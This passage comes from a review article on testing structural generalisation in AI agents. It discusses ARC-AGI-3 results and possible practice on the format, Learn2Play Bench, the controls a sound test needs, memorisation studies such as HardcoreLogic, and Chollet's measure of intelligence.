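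Banwait's own agent shows how far results on public and hidden games can differ. Running on a single graphics processor, it finished 143 of the 183 public levels and scored 59% in one pass. It scored 16.5 on the hidden games in the competition. The hidden games are harder, and a nine-hour limit for the whole set may also have lowered its score.

### New rules or a familiar format?

The semi-private games provide the main evidence for structural generalisation. Models are unlikely to have memorised them, although ARC Prize accepts a small risk of leaks when it sends them through outside APIs. Their mechanics also differ from those of the public games. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it can have done little trial and error. Its notes recorded objects, rules and planned moves in a compact notation that it made up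 during play.

There is also evidence that agents can learn a game's rules and not just routes through its levels. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), an agent wrote the rules of two public games as formal models. When tested on screens from random play that the agent had not seen, the frozen models accepted every valid move.

The opposing argument is that models now know the ARC-AGI-3 family of games from training. The launch paper describes how a developer could generate huge numbers of similar tasks, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful attempts. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' numerical colour code in its reasoning, though the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

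A low action count is also compatible with this explanation, because a player who already expects doors, keys and energy bars needs fewer experiments to learn how ls20 works.

The timing of the scores is also loosely consistent with models having practised on the format. Zeng and colleagues noted in September that no model with a training cut-off before ARC-AGI-3's release had scored above 30% with the official harness. But later models are also stronger in other ways, so the dates alone can't separate practice on the format from general improvement. A cut-off date also may not show what a model practised on, because developers can generate games for reinforcement learning after collecting the pretraining text.

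Researchers argued about this when Opus 5 reached 30% on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed the result to better logical reasoning. Ning found a much smaller gain over Opus 4.8 on WITNESS, and Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on one game with an unusual combination of rules. Ning thought this was consistent with training on data from the same genre. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated regression, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that the gains were broader, but still far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

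Later results also support Ning's position. GPT-6 Astra scored twice as high as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. Ning and colleagues tested both models on the private WITNESS games, where Opus 5 was slightly ahead on the first five levels and GPT-6 Astra over all twenty. The two benchmarks use different harnesses, which could explain part of the difference between their results.

*Continual-ARC* (2026) tests whether success depends on the particular public games. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 28 new games for ARC Prize's engine, with mechanics designed to differ from the public ones. Opus 5.5 then solved all 112 new levels it played and all 100 public ones. Memorised solutions can't explain its success on the new levels. However, the same model wrote and played the new games, several are versions of well-known puzzles, and no person has tried them. The new games also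 keep ARC-AGI-3's grid, controls and level structure, so the results don't show how much the format helps.

The two cases are partly compatible. If developers trained on thousands of similar games, success on the semi-private ones would still be generalisation to new sets of rules, much like AdA's success on held-out XLand tasks. It would be weaker evidence that models can handle an interactive problem unlike anything they have practised. The public record supports this broader conclusion less well than generalisation to new rules, because the developers haven't disclosed enough about their training to rule out practice on the format. ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals.

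### Learn2Play Bench: rules that defy expectations

*Learn2Play Bench* has 20 text games with hidden rules, some of which deliberately contradict common sense, making prior expectations less useful. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard does not. Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, the agent is told the goal and the available actions. It plays each game five or ten times, and its weights do not change.

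Ten of the games repeat exactly the same instance, so an agent can improve just by copying moves that worked before. The other ten keep the core rule but change the characters, objects or layout each time, so the agent faces held-out instances and has to carry over something more general than specific moves. The rules of all 20 games are meant to be new to the model, which makes its first attempt at any of them a test on a held-out game.

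The researchers rescaled the scores in the table to make the games comparable. Learning gain is the average score in the last few rounds minus the average in the first few. OpenCode is a harness that lets the model use files and run commands.

| Player | Best round | Average | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
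| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Opus 5, OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Opus 5, full record of earlier rounds | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Opus 5, no memory between rounds | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Top five people | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |

Without memory, Opus 5 did not improve from round to round, so its gains in the other conditions probably came from experience with the game. The best person reached 84.3, above every model, but the researchers ranked people by their best round, which inflates that figure. The strongest models were ahead on average score.

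The researchers suggest that complete records of earlier rounds can be more useful than summaries, because a summary may turn a wrong guess into a rule. In one game about combining ingredients, a single failed combination led an agent to write a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. With the model Kimi K3, full records beat every method that summarises or extracts lessons. With Opus 5, however, a method that writes short lessons after each round did slightly better than full records on every measure.

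Agents tended to learn more slowly in the reshuffled games, and the weaker models usually lost more. Knowing a rule was not always enough to play well. In a game about running a haunted inn, one agent learned which rooms were safe for which guests, but it filled them without planning ahead and had no safe room left for a later guest.

### Known rules, new levels

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) removes the need to discover a game's rules. A language model reads the source code of a game and has to produce a small player that can run without it. The player is either a Python program or a neural network whose weights the language model writes directly instead of training them. Lehmann used 20 unpublished games in the style of ARC-AGI-3.

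The study holds out about half of each game's levels, including the last, and five of its ten renderings (ways of drawing the same board). It also starts some levels from positions that the language model has not seen. These tests change the instances and the interface but keep the rules, which the language model knows. The table shows results on held-out levels for the four strongest language models, which could revise their players after feedback, and for networks that Lehmann trained in the usual way.

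| Player | Held-out levels solved |
|---|---|
| Python program | 97–100% |
| Network designed by the language model | 68–90% |
| Fixed network, weights written by the language model | 33–56% |
| Fixed network, weights trained on the visible levels | 11% at most |

The trained network was large enough for the task, since it could fit the held-out levels when Lehmann trained it on them. But the comparison is uneven, because the language models read the rules, while the trained networks had only 15 to 30 level starts per game to learn from. Drawing familiar levels in a new way lowered the trained networks' performance by 34 to 79 percentage points and that of the written ones by no more than 8. The trained networks had apparently tied their moves to particular shapes and colours, as Wan-R1 seems to have done with maze textures.

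The near-perfect programs, like the rule cards in WITNESS, suggest that new levels are easy for a strong model once it has the rules. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, however, the programs solved only 43% to 75% of held-out levels, even though the language models had the source code and may already have known the games. This doesn't contradict the high scores on the leaderboard, because writing one program in advance that handles every level is harder than choosing moves during play.

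Lehmann also tried to improve the written networks with reinforcement learning. PPO's first update removed most of their success, and so did random changes of the same size. When Lehmann trained the best language model's network designs from scratch, they solved 1% of the test levels.

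## What a test of structural generalisation has to control

A test of structural generalisation has to exclude other explanations for an agent's success or failure. An agent may fail on a task with a new rule because the task is also longer, looks different or allows too few moves. If it succeeds, it may have met the rule before.

| What the experimenter should do | False conclusion this prevents |
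|---|---|
| List the primitives and check that training lacks the held-out ones | The agent coped with a new rule (it had practised that rule in another task) |
| Match difficulty and solution length | The agent can't handle new rules (the test tasks were just longer or harder) |
| Test with the rule stated and with it hidden | The agent can't use the rule (it only failed to discover it) |
| Check for exposure in pretraining | The agent worked out the rule (it had read about it) |
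| Keep the harness the same | The model generalises better (it only got more memory or better tools) |
| Give people or a solver the same tasks | The agent failed (the task was impossible) |

A random split can leave the same rule in both the training and test sets, as XLand-MiniGrid shows, so a program should search every training task for the held-out rule, or for the held-out pair in a recombination test. The agent also needs some way to tell that a new rule applies, which is Irpan and Song's condition of unchanged optimality.

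### An invented example

Suppose a language model trains on small Sokoban levels and then gets these scores. The numbers are made up.

| Test | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| New levels of the training type | 90% |
| Larger levels, same rules | 60% |
| Old size, boxes that stick together, rule not stated | 20% |
| Old size, boxes that stick together, rule stated | 70% |

New rules play no part in the drop from 90% to 60%, and the agent may not be making more mistakes per move on the larger levels. If those levels take five times as many moves and the agent makes mistakes at the same rate per move, it should solve $0.9^5$, or 59%, of them. If they take only twice as many, it should solve 81%, and the remaining 21 points need another explanation.

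The drop from 90% to 20% can't come from a larger grid, but levels with sticky boxes may still need longer solutions. Researchers can control for length by using a solver to select sticky-box levels whose shortest solutions are as long as those in training. Even then, the new levels may be harder to learn.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of difficulty by training new agents directly on each altered version of Amidar, a game in which the player earns points by travelling along line segments while avoiding enemies. Each version changed one thing and kept the rules the same. The new agents reached 77% of the original reward when a few segments were already filled in, and 90% when the player started somewhere else. The original agent often stood still in these versions, so it had failed at tasks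 that an agent could learn.

A fresh agent's score can be a poor reference. With some of the enemies removed, the fresh agent earned only 14% of the original reward, although removing enemies is unlikely to make the game harder. The training run may have gone badly, so it also helps to have scores from people or a solver.

In the Sokoban example, suppose a model trained directly on sticky levels solves 75% of them. Then about 15 of the 70 lost points are probably due to the levels being harder, and the other 55 to the unfamiliar rule.

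The agent's 20% score may not reflect any generalisation, because the old strategy still works in sticky levels where the boxes never need to touch. If a solver that follows the old rules also completes 20% of the levels, the score is no evidence that the agent adapted to the new rule. The designer can avoid this by keeping only levels in which every solution that worked under the old rules fails.

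Stating the rule raises the score by 50 points, which suggests that the agent can usually follow the rule when told it but mostly fails to discover it. The extra text could help in other ways, so the test needs a control text of similar length, like the one Ning and colleagues compared with their rule card. The agent also needs to be able to restart or undo a push. Otherwise, the 20% score is weak evidence of how well it can discover rules by experiment.

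With the rule stated, the agent scores 70%, still 20 points below its score on familiar levels. But if an agent trained directly on the new levels reaches only 75%, only 5 of those points are left to explain.

All four scores have to come from the same harness. On WITNESS, access to code more than doubled Opus-5's score, so a model that had access to code in only one of these tests could appear to gain 30 points from knowing the rule. Any limit on moves also has to suit the larger levels.

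The 60% and the 20% depend on how much the designer enlarged the grid and on the rule added, so they don't show that new rules are harder than larger levels in general. A much larger grid could have lowered the 60% to 5%, and a milder rule could have left the score at 85%.

### A separate test set for each change

Some of these ideas come from research on animals. In the trap-tube task, an animal has to use a stick to push food out of a transparent tube without losing it in a trap. Most of the chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and crows that learned the task kept avoiding the trap even after experimenters made it harmless by turning the tube over. Their success on the original task had not shown whether they understood what a trap does.

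Wenke, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *Reasoning and Generalization in RL*, built a grid version in which the agent uses a tool to clear a path to a reward. They altered it in three ways:

- Perceptual changes vary the sizes, positions and orientations of the objects.
- Structural changes vary the objects' colours.
- Symbolic changes swap the tool's properties with those of another object, such as the trap, so the agent has to find out which object works as the tool.

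Each of the three kinds of change has its own test set, and so does each combination of them, making seven in all. The name "structural" is misleading here because new colours change the interface but not the rules.

Agents trained on a single version of the task learned it in all five training runs, but they failed every version that differed from the original. Wenke and colleagues then trained agents on tasks with all three changes at once. These agents solved 24% of such tasks. When tested on one change at a time, they solved 40% of tasks with symbolic changes, 2% with perceptual changes and none with new colours.

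Oddly, agents did better with three changes than with only new colours. Perhaps swapping the tool with a barrier sometimes puts a movable object right next to the reward, which would make the task easier. If so, the test sets differ in difficulty as well as in the kind of change, so we can't compare their scores directly.

An average success rate can hide failures even when only one feature of the task varies. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, compared two agents that had to collect a reward in a square room. When the reward was always in the southern part, they succeeded 99% and 97% of the time. With the reward in the north, one agent still succeeded 99% of the time, while the other, which had trained only with rewards in the south, dropped to 23%. Déletang and colleagues recommend dividing the tasks into groups and estimating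 the success rate in each.

### Uncertainty with few families

If a test has eight held-out families, each with its own new rule, and the agent reaches the pass mark on four, the exact 95% interval for the share of new families it would pass runs from about 16% to 84%. An agent with a true pass rate at the lower bound would pass four or more of the eight only 2.5% of the time. Even passing all eight gives an interval from 63% to 100%. With five held-out tasks, as in Meta-World's ML10, the interval for an agent that passes none still reaches 52%.

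Adding levels to each family hardly helps. If there are $F$ families with $L$ levels each, the standard error of the average success rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma^2}{FL}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true success rates across families, and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of a single level's result within a family. Adding levels shrinks only the second term.

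For example, suppose success rates average 50% across families with a standard deviation of 35 points, which makes $\sigma^2$ about 0.13. Eight families with ten levels each give a standard error of 13.0 points. With 1,000 levels per family, the standard error falls only to 12.4 points. Eighty families with ten levels each reduce it to 4.1 points, using a tenth as many levels in total. Unfortunately, adding levels takes a designer almost no work, while adding rules does.

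These calculations treat the test families as a random sample of the families the claim is about. Designers usually pick families by hand, and several may share a mechanic, so the true uncertainty is often larger. A high score on rules from one generator mainly supports a claim about other rules from that generator. The result also depends on the training run, since a different random seed might produce an agent that fails different families.

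### HardcoreLogic and suspected memorisation

A language model may have read about a famous puzzle many times. In *HardcoreLogic*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this familiarity by altering ten kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and the Tower of Hanoi, to make 5,250 new ones. They report that average accuracy across 21 models fell from about 64% on the original puzzles to 35% on the altered ones, and conclude that the models rely heavily on memorisation.

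However, several kinds of change contribute to the overall drop. Liang and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of each for models with downloadable weights. The table shows some of the estimates, in percentage points.

| Puzzle | Larger search space | New form | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binario | −74 | – | – |
| Sudoku | −39 | −23 | −14 |
| Minesweeper | −25 | 0 | −30 |
| Navigation | – | – | −6 |
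| Skyscraper | – | – | −4 |

Larger search spaces, from bigger grids or fewer given cells, mostly lowered scores more than new rules did. This could simply mean those puzzles were harder. A model also got no credit if it used up its limit of 32,768 tokens (pieces of words), which is more likely on long puzzles.

One of the new Sudoku rules requires both main diagonals to contain every digit. The puzzles for this rule have several solutions under the ordinary rules but only one under the new rule, so a model that ignores it will probably get them wrong. But making the puzzles this way required leaving more cells empty, and a solver had to search more to solve them. Some of the 14 points may therefore be due to the puzzles being harder.

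The Minesweeper result is cleaner. Normally, a number shows how many of the surrounding squares contain mines. Under the new rule, it shows how many separate groups those mines form. In the example below, where M marks a mine, the centre square would normally show 3, but it shows 2 because two of the mines touch and count as one group.

```
M M .
. 2 .
. . M
```

A solver needs fewer guesses for these puzzles than for the originals, yet the models' accuracy fell by 30 points. Writing the numbers as letters made almost no difference, so the models did not depend on the usual notation. They may have kept counting mines as they did in the originals, which would support the memorisation explanation.

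But the new rule also requires the model to keep track of which mines touch, which Liang and colleagues suggest is hard for language models, so a puzzle that is easy for a solver may still be hard for a language model. To separate the explanations, one could check whether the models' wrong deductions would be right if the numbers counted mines. If most of them would be, the models were probably following the old rule.

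*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) made 149 variants of 25 famous logic puzzles, changing details and answers but keeping the structure of the reasoning. Eleven models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the variants. The human scores serve as a control, showing that the variants were not simply too hard.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed famous puzzles to make them trivially easy. The models did worse on the easy versions than on the originals, so greater difficulty can't explain the drop. The researchers also moved each easy puzzle to a new setting while keeping its logic. If a model fails the easy version but solves the same problem in the new setting, the familiar wording probably triggered a memorised answer.

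A model that shows signs of memorisation may still have learned something general. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) found that models got better at reasoning during fine-tuning even as they memorised more of the training puzzles. The models tested on HardcoreLogic, such as GPT-5, date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

### Chollet's definitions

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguishes tasks that are new to the trained system from tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. He calls success on the second kind "developer-aware generalisation". The distinction matters because developers who know the test tasks can build solutions into the system, even if it never trains on those tasks.

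He also describes three degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation is success on new samples from a known source, and he puts CoinRun's new levels in this category. Broad generalisation is success across a wide category of related tasks, including situations the developers could not have foreseen. Extreme generalisation is success on entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

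In Chollet's view, a high score alone can't establish broad or extreme generalisation, because developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or training data. For example, a program could store a good response to each of a huge number of game situations and, in a new situation, use the response stored for the most similar one. With enough data, it could play any video game well but would generalise very little.

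He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill. Roughly, a system's rating on a task is

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}.$$

If two agents start with the same knowledge and both reach 70% under a new rule, the one that needed 10 practice levels rates higher than the one that needed 10,000.

Chollet measures prior knowledge by the length of computer programs. Let $H(S)$ be the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough, and $H(S \mid A)$ the length of the shortest program that produces this solution when it can use everything in the untrained agent $A$. The agent's prior knowledge of the task is

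$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid A)}{H(S)}.$$

If the shortest solution takes 1,000 bits from scratch but only 300 given the agent, $P$ is 0.7. No general method can compute these lengths, so the formula is more useful as a guide than as a measurement. In practice, Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge and listing the knowledge a test assumes.

For games, he proposes that an independent referee create secret variants of the game an agent trained on. The best simple program for the original game should no longer be the best for the variants, which rules out variants that only add new levels. The agent then practises each variant, and its score depends on how much practice it needs to reach a set level of skill. This test measures adaptation, so an agent could do well on it and still fail a zero-shot test.

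Chollet's advice to make tasks by hand partly conflicts with the need for many families, because people can make only a limited number of tasks this way. He prefers handmade tasks because developers could work out how a fixed generator operates or use it to produce unlimited training data. WITNESS is a compromise, with generated rules and a private test set. Chollet also suggests a generator that keeps learning and so keeps producing new kinds of task. One weakness he lists in his own benchmark, ARC, is that it doesn't measure how much generalisation each task requires.

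### The objection that no task is wholly new

One could object that no test task is wholly new. A level with sticky boxes still has a grid, walls, targets and the same four moves. If a task had nothing in common with training, nothing the agent had learned could help. Chollet makes this point with the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that all optimisation methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. On this view, structural generalisation is just interpolation described more abstractly, and an agent fails because the test task is too different from its training.

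Novelty can come in degrees, and the degree affects performance. Gangloff and Hůla's network, for example, did much worse on new combinations of rules when training had kept two groups of rules apart than when training had mixed them freely, although neither test was wholly new.

An experimenter can grade how novel a held-out rule is by counting the training tasks that contain the rules most similar to it. The experimenter can also remove those similar rules from training, retrain the agent and measure how far its score falls. A third method is to compare how much practice the trained agent and an untrained one need to learn the held-out rule. If both need the same amount, the earlier training did not help. The term $1 - P$ in Chollet's formula could also serve as a grade, since it is the share of the solution that the agent doesn't already have.

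Grading how new a task is by program length makes the grade depend on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for a task differ by at most a constant that is the same for every task. That difference hardly matters for long programs, but a PuzzleScript rule is a single line, so the choice of language could decide whether it counts as new. Designers should settle on their list of primitives before they see any results. Retraining without the test task's closest relatives avoids most of this problem because it measures the effect of training experience, although someone still has to decide which tasks count as relatives.

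These methods work best for agents trained from scratch, such as those in XLand, because the experimenters know every task the agent has practised. Outside researchers can't search the pretraining data of most commercial language models, and retraining one without certain puzzles would be far too expensive. They have to rely on rougher evidence, such as whether anyone had published the rule before the model's training ended.
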